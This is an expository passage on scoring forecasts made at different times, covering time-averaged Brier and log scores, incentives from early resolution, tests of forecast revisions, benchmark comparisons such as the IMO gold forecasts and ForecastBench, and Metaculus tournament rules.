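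The best first forecast p is 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.32), or about 47%. An honest forecaster who says 36% and then 20% expects a score of 0.220, while one who exaggerates by saying 47% and then 20% expects a better, lower score of 0.213. Exaggerating helps because the first forecast counts for the whole average if the question resolves Yes before the second forecast, but only half if it resolves No.

Always dividing by two periods, and entering zero for any time after the event, fixes this. The first forecast then always has a weight of one half, and it contributes 0.18(1 − p)² + 0.32p² to the expected score. The value of p that minimizes this is 0.18 ÷ 0.50 = 36%, which is the honest forecast. The expected scores become 0.179 for the honest forecaster and 0.185 for the exaggerator.

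The distortion can be much larger. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for a year. When the score is averaged only over the time the question is open, the first two weeks make up the whole average if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting 74%.

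Some questions can resolve No early but Yes only at the end, such as whether a system will stay in service until a certain date. Forecasters on these questions have the opposite incentive, to start too low. If either answer can come early, the direction of the incentive depends on the details.

Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw in the rules of several forecasting websites. On Good Judgment Open, for example, the crowd's early forecasts gave a very high probability that Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. This was broadly what the rule encouraged, although they doubted that forecasters were gaming it on purpose. People can also drift towards whatever a score has rewarded in the past.

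The organisation behind the Good Judgment Project told Sempere and Lawsen that it had reported the problem during the government tournament, but that other participants voted against fixing it. Some early forecasts in the data Schuler and colleagues used may therefore have been responses to a flawed rule. Sempere and Lawsen also wondered whether the flaw had helped one of the project's methods, that of pushing the crowd's average towards 0% or 100%, but they guessed that the effect was small.

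The weights don't have to be equal, but scorers must fix them in advance. If an event has probability p, and its score carries weight a after a Yes and weight b after a No, the best report under the Brier score is

ap ÷ (ap + b(1 − p)).

This equals p only when a and b are equal (leaving aside forecasts of 0% and 100%). Schuler and colleagues mention that a scorer could set the weights afterwards, for instance from newspaper coverage or Google searches, but advise against it because forecasters need to know the incentives beforehand. The formula shows that such weights can also reward misreporting. If a milestone attracts three times as much coverage when it happens as when it doesn't, a forecaster who believes 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 25%.

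Linear weights make the problem of early endings worse if the scorer divides only by the weights of the days before resolution. In the two-period example, the best first report rises from 47% to 54%. Dividing by the weights of all the scheduled days brings it back to 36%. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests AI agents by replaying world events, averages a daily skill score over the days a question is open, counting each day before an agent's first forecast as zero. This kind of formula is safe for questions with a fixed end, but if an event can end the question sooner, the scorer needs to divide by the scheduled length.

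Metaculus enters zero for the days after an early resolution and calls this "score truncation". Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the fault this corrects, so they recommend the same method when they advise against truncating. Metaculus explains the method by treating each day as a separate question whose weight nobody can change later. Zero means no better than chance on Metaculus's scale but is a perfect Brier score. Either value removes the incentive to exaggerate, since the forecaster can't influence it. But with the Brier score, everyone on a question that ends early gets perfect scores for the remaining days, so averages are comparable only between people who answered the same questions.

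Scoring that rewards honest forecasts can give little credit for foreseeing an early breakthrough. Suppose a question about an AI solution to a Millennium problem by the end of 2030 had opened in mid-September 2025, and the September 2026 proof had settled it. It would have been open for about 12 of its scheduled 63 months. A constant forecast of 40% would score about 0.07 and a constant forecast of 20.4% about 0.12, a gap of 0.05, compared with 0.27 when each forecast is scored once. Metaculus users complain about such small scores often enough that the site's FAQ addresses them.

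#### Impatient forecasters

Fixed weights can't stop forecasters from caring more about rewards that come sooner. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, analyse forecasters who receive their reward as soon as the outcome is known. A forecaster who says Yes to a five-year question may be proved right next month, but one who says No must wait five years. If the forecaster values a reward after the first period 1 + r times as much as the same reward after the second, the best single forecast in the two-period example is

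(0.36 + 0.2r) ÷ (1 + 0.2r).

This gives 37% when r is 0.1 and 42% when r is 0.5, so mild impatience has a smaller effect than the faulty average. Hoga and Lehmann still found strong evidence in Metaculus data that forecasters respond to this incentive, and concluded that forecasts of such events probably overstate the chance of an early occurrence.

One of the top forecasters on another platform described the temptation on a question about whether the American government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. A Yes would bring a lot of points soon, the forecaster wrote, but a No was probably five years away, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". Awarding all points on the scheduled closing date would remove the difference in timing, but few people would work hard for points they wouldn't receive until 2030.

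#### Which early resolutions belong in a review?

Early endings can also mislead someone who reviews a set of forecasts later, even if every forecast was honest. Suppose 1,000 unrelated milestones each have a 20% chance of happening by 2030 and a 4% chance of happening in the first year. After that year, about 40 have resolved Yes and none has resolved No. A reviewer who scores only the resolved questions would see that events forecast at 20% happened every time, and wrongly conclude that the forecasts were far too low.

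Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured the effect on Metaculus, using 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 events that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of these events had deadlines after that month, such as the Taliban's capture of the presidential palace in Kabul, which had a deadline in September 2026. Including the 35 events raised the frequency of Yes outcomes for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

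Lehmann proposes leaving out every question whose scheduled date is still in the future, even if the answer is known. Under this rule, a calibration check in December 2026 should exclude the 2030 forecasts about Millennium problems. Those forecasts can illustrate how scores work, but a fair test must also include the milestones that people expected by 2030 and that haven't happened yet. Metaculus already adjusts for this problem in its public track record.

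### Do the revisions make sense?

A time average can't show whether a forecaster changed a probability for good reasons. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* gives the example of one model that starts at 70% and falls to 30%, and another that stays at 30% throughout. If the event doesn't happen, the steady model gets the better average score. But the first model's 70% may have been justified by the information it had at the time, and its change to 30% by later news.

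Over many questions, good revisions have a recognisable pattern. A forecaster who expects to say 50% next week should say 50% now. The average of the possible next forecasts should therefore equal the present one, and mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. In the two-period example, the probability starts at 36%. It jumps to 100% if the event happens in the first period and falls to 20% otherwise, and the average is

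0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20% = 36%.

On a question about whether an event will happen by a deadline, honest forecasts usually fall while nothing happens. Occasional jumps to 100%, when the event does happen, balance these falls. A reviewer who looks only at open questions would see the falls without the jumps and might mistake good forecasting for growing pessimism.

Regnier (2014), in *Efficient probability sequences*, turned this idea into tests. Regnier calls a forecasting system efficient if nobody could improve its latest forecast by using only its earlier ones. An efficient system must meet three testable conditions: events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time at every lead time, the average revision from any given starting point is zero, and one revision doesn't help predict the next. A forecaster is probably reacting to news too slowly if rises tend to follow rises, and probably overreacting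 if falls tend to follow rises.

The simplest test compares each revision with the one before it across many questions. A reviewer fits a straight line to the pairs and checks whether its slope differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Another test groups forecasts into bands, such as 50–60%, and checks whether each band's average stays the same at the next forecast.

Regnier's example of two imaginary systems shows what the tests add. Each system forecasts the same kind of event twice, giving a probability of either 60% or 40% the first time and either 80% or 20% the second.

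| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of first forecast | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score of second forecast | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Average second forecast after a first forecast of 60% | 60% | 44% |
| Average second forecast after a first forecast of 40% | 40% | 47% |

Both systems are perfectly calibrated at each date and have identical scores at each date under any scoring rule, so no choice of time weights could distinguish them. But System 2's second forecast ignores information in its first. The event happens a third of the time when its forecast goes from 60% to 20%, but 14% of the time when it goes from 40% to 20%. Combining the two forecasts could lower the Brier score at the second date from 0.160 to 0.149.

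Regnier later applied such methods to real forecasts in *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times* (2018), and found evidence that both the US National Hurricane Center's wind forecasts and statistical election forecasts could be improved without new kinds of data.

Another check uses the sum of a forecast's squared changes over time, which Foster and Stine study in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021). For a Yes-or-No event whose forecast starts at probability p, this sum, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, should average p(1 − p). If the average is higher, the forecaster is moving too much, and if it is lower, too little.

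Two sequences in Regnier's paper show why the check needs many events. The FiveThirtyEight blog's forecasts of a Republican majority in the US Senate after the 2012 election included 42.5%, 55%, 47.5%, 19.8%, 8.1% and 4.7%, and the Republicans did not win a majority. The squared changes add up to 0.12, about half the expected 0.24. Before Hurricane Sandy, the National Hurricane Center gave New York a 14% chance of tropical-storm winds on a certain day, then 31%, 42%, 80% and 92%, and the winds came. Those squared changes add up to 0.21, compared with an expected 0.12. Neither sequence is evidence of bad forecasting, since totals for single events vary widely.

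*Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts* (2026) examines how high a probability climbs before the event fails to happen. A forecaster who once said 50% and saw nothing happen did not necessarily make a mistake, though this is a common impression. If well-calibrated forecasts start at 20%, up to 40% of them can reach 50% at some point, and half of those at 50% should then end in No. Up to a quarter of all questions that end in No will therefore have reached 50% along the way.

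Most checks on revisions don't require final outcomes, so researchers could compare successive forecasts about AI in 2040 now, provided they include the milestones that have already happened. But a forecaster who knows nothing can still pass, either by saying 50% every day or by moving up and down at random in a way that satisfies the martingale condition. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, prove that the whole sequence is calibrated only if the condition still holds when the outcome is added as the last step. They also note that testing whether revisions average zero and are uncorrelated normally requires extra assumptions about how the revisions behave, and they offer a test that doesn't.

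A panel might raise its probability for an AI milestone in five surveys in a row. If rises and falls were equally likely, this would happen to a good panel about one time in 32. Finding the same pattern on 20 related milestones would add much less evidence than finding it on 20 independent ones.

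## How can forecasters who spoke on different dates be compared?

Time averages suit people who forecast on the same platform while a question is open. They are little help in comparing two people who each spoke once, three years apart. Scorers can instead judge each of them against a contemporary benchmark, such as what a crowd said on the day of the forecast. One such score is

score = ln(p ÷ b),

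where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened and b is the benchmark's probability for the same outcome. This equals the forecaster's log score minus the benchmark's. Matching the benchmark earns zero and beating it earns a positive score.

One forecaster might give an event 20% early on, when the crowd says 2.3%, and another might give it 80% later, when the crowd says 60%.

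| Forecaster | Own forecast | Crowd that day | Ordinary log score if Yes | Relative score if Yes | Relative score if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 2.3% | −1.61 | +2.16 | −0.20 |
| Late | 80% | 60% | −0.22 | +0.29 | −0.69 |

If the event happens, the late forecaster gets a much better ordinary score, but the early one gets a better relative score. Disagreeing with the crowd improves the early forecaster's relative score on average only if the event's true chance was above about 8.5%, and the late forecaster's only if it was above about 71%.

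The relative score is still proper if the scorer keeps the forecaster's own influence out of the benchmark. The forecaster then can't change the benchmark's part of the score, so the best report is the same as under the plain log score. Otherwise, in a market with few traders, someone could push the price away from their real belief and then get credit for disagreeing with it.

There are several ways to compare a forecaster with others. Metaculus used to compare a forecaster with the median of everyone else's forecasts. Its newer Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and each other forecaster's. The Peer score is easier to do well on, because a crowd's combined forecast usually scores better than its members do on average. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) takes each forecast's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of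 the crowd median at that time. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) rescales Brier scores so that each question's scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one on every day.

### The olympiad forecasts

AI systems first reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, in July 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI threatens humanity, had discussed the possibility in November 2021. Christiano set out their odds early the next year in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

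Also in 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts joined the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI and other dangers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters put the probability of the olympiad result at 2.3% and the experts put it at 8.6%. Meanwhile, a reader of Christiano's post had opened a play-money market on Manifold, and another reader bet its price down from 58% to 40%.

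| Date | Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Christiano | AI built before the contest can win gold, 2022–2025 | 8% |
| Early 2022 | Yudkowsky | Same | 16% |
| 2022 | Manifold, after the reader's bet | Gold by the end of 2025 | 40% |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | Gold by 2025 | 2.3% |
| 2022 | Tournament experts | Gold by 2025 | 8.6% |
| July 2025 | Manifold, after OpenAI announced its result | Gold by the end of 2025 | 93% |

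Christiano and Yudkowsky can be compared without any crowd. As *Beyond Brier* points out, subtracting the same benchmark from everybody's score on a question changes the level of the scores but not their order. Christiano proposed that Yudkowsky should earn one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold, and that Christiano should earn an eighth of a bit if none did. These are log ratios in base 2:

log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 and log₂(92 ÷ 84) ≈ 0.13.

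One bit means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano suspected Yudkowsky would want more credit than that and suggested stating a higher probability in advance to earn it.

A commenter thought even a doubling was far too much for one question on which neither man had spent much effort, and would have changed the weights by a factor of about 1.05 instead. Christiano mostly agreed, saying that neither forecaster had particularly careful views. The log ratio measures how well each stated number did, but not how much thought went into it or whether the same person would do well on the next question.

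Comparing either man with someone who forecast in 2025 does require a benchmark, and the three available for 2022 give very different answers.

| Benchmark | Christiano, 8% | Yudkowsky, 16% | Imaginary early forecaster, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | +1.25 | +1.94 | +2.16 |
| Experts, 8.6% | −0.07 | +0.62 | +0.84 |
| Manifold, 40% | −1.61 | −0.92 | −0.69 |

The imaginary late forecaster, who said 80% when the crowd said 60%, scores +0.29. All three early forecasters score higher than that with the superforecasters as the benchmark, two do with the experts, and none does with the market.

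The Manifold price is probably the weakest of the three benchmarks, since one reader could move it by 18 percentage points. That reader also complained that the bet would tie up play money for years. The forecasts also cover different events. In a comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that his 8% was for an AI built before the contest, while some of the earlier discussion had been about the end of 2025. A commenter on another public bet, *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, forecast 30–35%, but for an AI that had not trained on past contest problems. Using any of these figures as a benchmark for another requires guessing how much the difference in wording affected the forecasts.

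A small crowd also makes it easier to earn credit. Suppose an event has a true chance of 20%, and the median of a handful of early forecasters is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. Someone who says 20% gains about 0.035 on average. If a large crowd has settled on 20% a year later, the same forecast gains nothing. The early forecaster was better than the crowd at the time, but beating a few people is a smaller achievement than beating several hundred. Including older forecasts makes the crowd bigger, but those forecasts were made without the latest news. Himmelstein and colleagues treat this trade-off between recency and crowd size as a central problem in combining forecasts.

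The best reply is to choose several benchmarks before seeing the results and publish the score against each. Yudkowsky's 16% then scores between −0.92 and +1.94, depending on the benchmark. It clearly beat two organised panels, but there is no good evidence that it beat the most optimistic part of the public. The method works better on late forecasts. Someone who said 95% after OpenAI's announcement, when the market stood at 93%, would gain only 0.02 against any benchmark that included the news.

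### Estimating difficulty from everyone's scores

If no crowd answered the question on the day needed for comparison, as is often the case, a scorer can estimate how hard the question was on that day from the scores of everyone who answered it on any day. The adjustment can be large. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in seven language models' Brier scores to differences between the questions and only 0.5% to differences between the models, though seven models are too few to estimate the second figure precisely.

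Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, adapted a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different tests. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends on the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. Merkle and colleagues let the difficulty of a forecasting question change with the number of days left, t:

y = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−ct) + λθ + error.

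Here y is the probability the forecaster gave to the true answer, converted to a scale on which 50% is 0 and 90% is 1.28. The question's easiness is b₀ far in advance and b₁ on the last day, and c sets how quickly the easiness changes. θ is the forecaster's ability, and λ is how well the question separates good forecasters from bad ones.

Suppose average forecasters give the true answer a probability of 50% far in advance and 90% on the last day, and the question's easiness a month before the end is halfway between its early and final values. The model predicts that an average forecaster will give 74% a month ahead and 56% three months ahead. Someone who gives 74% three months ahead gets a higher ability estimate than someone who gives 90% on the last day, because 90% is only average for that day.

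Merkle and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts from 241 people in the Good Judgment Project who had answered nearly all of 133 questions with two possible answers. All but one of the questions became easier as the end approached. The researchers then hid 30% of the forecasts and tried to predict them from the rest. The model explained 43% of the variation, against about 15% for a version that used only the question and 5% for one that used only the forecaster.

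They also estimated some people's ability from ten forecasts and again from 66 others, repeating this with 20 different samples. The two estimates had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.48 for plain Brier scores and 0.59 for Brier scores standardised by question. The model's higher correlation is less impressive than it looks, because each measure was compared only with itself. The model rates people higher for giving extreme probabilities and lowers their rating only a little when they are wrong. People who are bold on one set of questions are probably bold on another, so some of the 0.73 may reflect style instead of accuracy.

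Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that their ability estimate isn't proper. Someone who is unsure which probability is right does best by reporting the median of the candidates, whereas under a proper score they would do best by reporting the mean. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, built proper scores into this kind of model and tested it more stringently. Their estimates from the project's first three years predicted people's Brier scores in the fourth year better than either the earlier Brier scores or the estimates from Merkle's model.

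A model in which a question's difficulty changes gradually fits AI milestones poorly, because a question can become much easier overnight. The olympiad question was still uncertain on 18 July 2025, and OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. The model would assign almost the same difficulty to both days, so it would credit someone who had read the news with forecasting skill. Comparing each forecast with a crowd forecast from the same day would account for the sudden change.

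#### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test of AI forecasters, has to compare systems released years apart that answered different questions. It uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out:

adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty.

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger measure a question's difficulty in one of two ways. If the question comes from a prediction market, its difficulty is the market's own Brier score. If it was generated from a data series, they estimate its difficulty by splitting every score into one part for the forecaster and another for the question. After adjusting for difficulty, a forecaster who scores 0.25 where the market scored 0.30 does better than one who scores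 0.06 where the market scored 0.04, because the first is 0.05 better than the market and the second is 0.02 worse.

In October 2025 the superforecasters led with 0.081, against 0.101 for the best AI system, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The two had answered no questions in common, because the superforecasters took part in July 2024 and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. ForecastBench therefore compared them on data-series questions through other models that had questions in common with each. For example, if the superforecasters beat an older model by 0.05 in 2024 and GPT-4.5 beat the same model by 0.03 in 2025, the superforecasters' implied lead is 0.02, provided that the older model forecast as well in 2025 as in 2024. It may not have, because its training data had aged by a year. ForecastBench therefore leaves models more than a year past the end of their training data out of its difficulty estimates.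 Combining the two gaps also adds error. If each has a standard error of 0.01, their difference has one of about 0.014.

By July 2026 the institute was reporting that the AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, had objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) that the comparison was partly an extrapolation from a single session in 2024. That is true, but it doesn't show whether the extrapolation favors the AI systems or the superforecasters.

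*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis published under a pseudonym, shows how much the choice of benchmark matters, even with 423,396 forecasts. On market questions, ForecastBench's adjusted score measures only the gap between the forecaster and the market price. On the 57 market questions from the 2024 session that had resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100 (lower is better). But ForecastBench uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while the forecasters saw a price ten days older. On the leaderboard's current scale, where higher is better, copying the newer price would score 72.3 and copying the older one 70.9. Of 273 entries, 34 beat the first figure and 69 beat the second, so the ten-day difference determines whether 35 entries appear to beat the market.

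Subtracting the market's score does not remove all the effects of difficulty either. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market on questions where its price was near 50%. Their scores relative to the market were on average 0.035 better on these questions than on nearly settled ones, a gap twice the size of the superforecasters' lead over the market. Someone who answers mostly uncertain questions could look better for that reason alone. In this case the effect was small, because it is weaker among good forecasters and the superforecasters' mix of questions happened not to give them this advantage.

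The method still seems to improve on plain averages. When the institute ran simulations with a known true ranking, the adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with that ranking, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score.

### The gambling score

Seismologists have a similar problem, since correctly predicting an earthquake where earthquakes are common takes little skill. Zhuang's gambling score, which Molchan and Romashkova (2010) discuss in *Gambling scores in earthquake prediction analysis*, treats forecasters as gamblers and pays more for a successful alarm when the event had a small prior probability. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, analyse a version in which the players share a pool of bets. If a forecaster says p, the reference says r, and m is the average of the two, the forecaster's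 payoff is

p ÷ m − 1 if the event happens,

(1 − p) ÷ (1 − m) − 1 if it doesn't.

The early forecaster from the start of this section would gain 0.79 or lose 0.10, and the late one would gain 0.14 or lose 0.33. These scores resemble the log ratio, but here the forecaster's own probability also affects the average in the denominator, which changes the incentives. A person who believes 20% and is scored against a reference of 2.3% expects to gain 0.079 by reporting 20%, but 0.094 by reporting 12%.

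The choice of reference can reverse the result. Serafini and colleagues considered 10,000 places that each had a 0.1% chance of an earthquake. One forecast gave exactly this probability, another gave a third of it, and the reference gave five times as much. The researchers scored each forecast separately against the reference and required a clear difference before naming a winner. The wrong forecast won 33% of the time and the right one less than 0.01% of the time.

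The gambling score is proper when two forecasters compete directly. With three or more, it favours those who exaggerate how far the truth is from the others' average. *A note on the ranking of earthquake forecasts* (2016) likewise found that a perfectly correct model may not rank first, however much data there is. Serafini and colleagues recommend using differences in Brier or log scores instead, with confidence intervals. The log ratio is a difference in log scores, so it avoids this fault.

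### Bold hits and linked milestones

It has another weakness, which is that one lucky hit can outweigh many misses. The early forecaster's hit scores 2.16, which is seven and a half times the late forecaster's and enough to offset ten misses. If many people with no skill each say 20% for ten unrelated events that the crowd correctly puts at 2.3%, they will lose about 1.5 on average. But about one in five of them will see at least one event happen, and a single hit is enough for a positive total. If those are the people we hear about, contrarians will look like good forecasters.

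A reviewer can reduce this problem by collecting everything a person forecast, including the misses, and by checking whether the ranking holds when the largest hit is removed. Brier differences are also less sensitive than log ratios to tiny benchmark probabilities. If the crowd had said 0.1% instead of 2.3%, the early hit's log ratio would rise from 2.16 to 5.30, but its Brier difference would rise only from 0.31 to 0.36. Few crowds can tell a 0.1% chance from a 2% one five years ahead, so both scores are worth reporting.

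Linked milestones are a more serious problem for AI forecasts. Adding log ratios is the same as multiplying probabilities, which makes sense for separate forecasts only if the events are independent. Suppose ten milestones depend on the same advance, so either all of them happen or none does. A forecaster gives each a 20% chance and the crowd gives each 2.3%. If they happen, adding the scores gives 21.6, which corresponds to odds of about 2.5 billion to one in the forecaster's favour. The right score is 2.16, or odds of about nine to one, because the ten milestones were effectively one event.

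Most milestones are less closely linked than this. If the scores on n questions have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.7, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth only 1.8.

The 2022 tournament is a real example. Its experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the scores that language models later reached on three other tests. Adding the log ratios for all four AI questions gives odds of about 65 to one in the experts' favour. Averaging them, which treats the four results as a single surprise, gives odds of about three to one. The right figure is probably closer to three to one, because progress in large language models contributed to all four results.

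The usual remedy is to sort questions into groups, such as mathematics, programming and robotics, then average the scores within each group and add the averages. The reviewer should choose the groups before seeing the scores, because the grouping can change the result as much as the choice of benchmark can. The groups still won't be fully independent if one general advance improves performance in all of them.

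### When is a lead more than luck?

AI questions resolve one at a time over years, and people tend to check the running scores just after something dramatic has happened. Ordinary significance tests require the reviewer to fix the number of questions in advance. Someone who repeats a 5% test after every new result will eventually declare a winner, even if the two forecasters are equally good.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) provides tests that remain valid whenever the reviewer chooses to stop. The measure of evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one unit and keeps betting that forecaster A will outscore forecaster B. The odds are set so that, if A is no better than B, the gambler can't expect to profit and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. A reviewer can therefore check the total after every question and conclude that A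 has been better if it reaches 20. The same method gives a range for the average gap in scores after each question, with a 95% chance that all the ranges are correct.

An earlier sequential test by Henzi and Ziegel tests the hypothesis that B is at least as good as A on every question. Rejecting it shows only that A was better on at least one question, which is unsurprising when two people have different specialities. Choe and Ramdas instead test who was better on average.

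In their baseball example, they compared FiveThirtyEight's probabilities with those implied by betting odds for 25,165 major-league games between 2010 and 2019. The odds were more accurate, but their lead became clear only after about 10,000 games. Differences between AI forecasters may be larger, in which case fewer questions would be enough. Still, *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a trial of an AI forecaster on 64 markets. The researchers who ran the trial said it was too small to distinguish the system's accuracy from that of the market consensus.

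The main results for these tests require scores with fixed limits, so differences in Brier score qualify, but log ratios qualify only if the scorer caps extreme probabilities. The basic version also assumes that forecasters learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Choe and Ramdas extend it to outcomes that arrive later, but ten forecasts made on one day in 2022 about related milestones are still not ten separate pieces of evidence. A reviewer would do better to enter each such group as one observation. Few people have made dated forecasts on more than a handful of separate AI subjects, so for most pairs of forecasters the test will not show which one is better.

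## What do tournaments and prediction markets do about early forecasts?

Forecasting platforms have to announce their rules before anyone forecasts, and the rules influence both when people join and where they rank. Metaculus rewrote its rules in 2016, 2023 and 2024, and it now runs several kinds of contest that differ in how they treat early forecasts.

### A score for every day

The Good Judgment Project's motto is "See the Future Sooner", which *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* uses as a definition of quality: a good forecast is accurate and came before other good forecasts. The project scored people daily. *How does GJP score predictions that change over time?* gives the example of someone who says 80% for six days and 40% for the last three, about an event that doesn't happen. The average Brier score is

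(6 × 0.8² + 3 × 0.4²) ÷ 9 = 0.48,

against 0.64 for someone who stays at 80%. The early mistake counts on six days out of nine. Changing to 40% a day sooner would have brought the average down to 0.43.

Good Judgment Open, the project's public website, uses the plain Brier average, so someone who joined that question for the last three days and forecast 40% would score 0.16. The site also compares each person's score with the median of all participants' Brier scores. This removes most of the benefit of joining after a question has become easy, because it is then easy for everyone.

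*Forecasting rules and their flaws* points out that the comparison encourages people to answer only the questions on which they think they know more than the crowd. Forecasters can also gain by copying the median forecast, because its score is usually better than the median of the scores, which the site uses for the comparison. Sempere and Lawsen describe a cruder trick, in which a forecaster makes bad forecasts from puppet accounts so that their real account looks better by comparison.

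### Metaculus and the last-minute forecaster

Metaculus wrote its 2016 rules in response to late forecasting. *New scoring system* said the rules would reward people for being right for as long as possible, "rather than just sneaking in with a prediction at the end". Metaculus acknowledged that a last-minute prediction now had very little effect, which it considered a drawback, and suggested possibly basing part of the score on the final forecast. It added up the points over all questions, which encouraged people to answer as many as they could.

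In late 2023 it replaced the points with two scores. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. On a Yes-or-No question it is

100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability given to the true answer, so 50% earns 0. The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's. Metaculus explains the time average with a question that stays open for five days and resolves Yes:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
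|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | none | 40% | 70% | 70% (carried forward) | 80% | |
| Baseline score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | +27 |

The average is (0 − 32 + 49 + 49 + 68) ÷ 5 = 26.8. A forecaster who said 99% on day 5 and nothing before would get 20, while one who said 70% from the start of day 1 would get 49.

This forecaster would have scored better by starting on day 3, with an average of 33, but nobody could know that on day 2. Someone who believes the probability is 40% expects a score of 0.4 × (−32) + 0.6 × 26, or about +3, for that day, and an honest forecast never has a negative expected Baseline score. So joining at once is better on average, though the expected gain from an uncertain early forecast is small.

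The Peer score gives a weaker reason to join early. Metaculus also enters 0 for missing days under this score, but here 0 means average accuracy. Forecasters who expect to do worse than others in the first week can therefore gain by waiting, as they can under the mean daily Brier score.

Tournaments add prizes on top of these scores. Until March 2024 Metaculus used a formula that penalised lateness twice:

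take = e^score × coverage.

The tournament's score compared each forecaster with the median of the others, and each person's prize was proportional to their take. A forecaster who scored 1 over the whole tournament had a take of 2.72. If the same person had joined every question at the halfway point and forecast just as well from then on, their score would have been 0.5, their coverage 50% and their take 0.82.

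Since then the prize has been proportional to the square of a forecaster's total score, and a negative total earns nothing. A forecaster who joins every question halfway through now gets half the total score and so about a quarter of the prize. On one leaderboard that Metaculus publishes, the winner had 3,833 points and the tenth-placed forecaster had 2,087. That is 1.8 times as many points, but the winner got 3.4 times as much money ($4,477 against $1,326).

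Squaring also rewards gambling. Suppose one strategy brings a guaranteed total of 100 points, and a bolder one brings 180 or nothing with equal chances. The bold strategy averages 90 points, but its average square is 16,200, against 10,000 for the safe one. Metaculus says the method is "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, because luck then largely cancels out. A tournament about AI progress may not meet that condition, because its questions are often linked.

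Adding up scores also rewards answering more questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one simple AI forecaster came 33rd out of 1,130 in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, in the bottom half of that group.

### Copying the crowd

A time average encourages people to have a forecast standing from the start, even if it's copied. The Metaculus community forecast, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, has an average Peer score of 14.8. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, it would have ranked among the site's top ten forecasters over every two-year period since 2016. Anyone who copied it faithfully would have done about as well. Copying a market price would also beat most entrants on ForecastBench, where Dominus found that 442 of 527 scored worse than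 the price they had seen.

Many Metaculus tournaments hide the community forecast for a time after a question opens. Under the older prize formula, organisers could also set the share of coverage that came from this hidden period. If the share was 50%, anyone who waited to see the community forecast lost at least half of their coverage, however short the hidden period was, and if it was 100%, they lost all of it.

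Without such a weight, hiding the community forecast does less to deter copying. If the forecast is hidden for the first tenth of a question's life, someone who starts copying as soon as it appears loses only about a tenth of the score. When a user raised the problem, Metaculus conceded that constant copying would earn a high Baseline score and suggested a leaderboard based only on the last forecast before the reveal. Its spot scores work this way, using only the forecast in place at one chosen moment, normally when the community forecast appears, regardless of how long it has been in place.

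### Scoring everyone at the same moment

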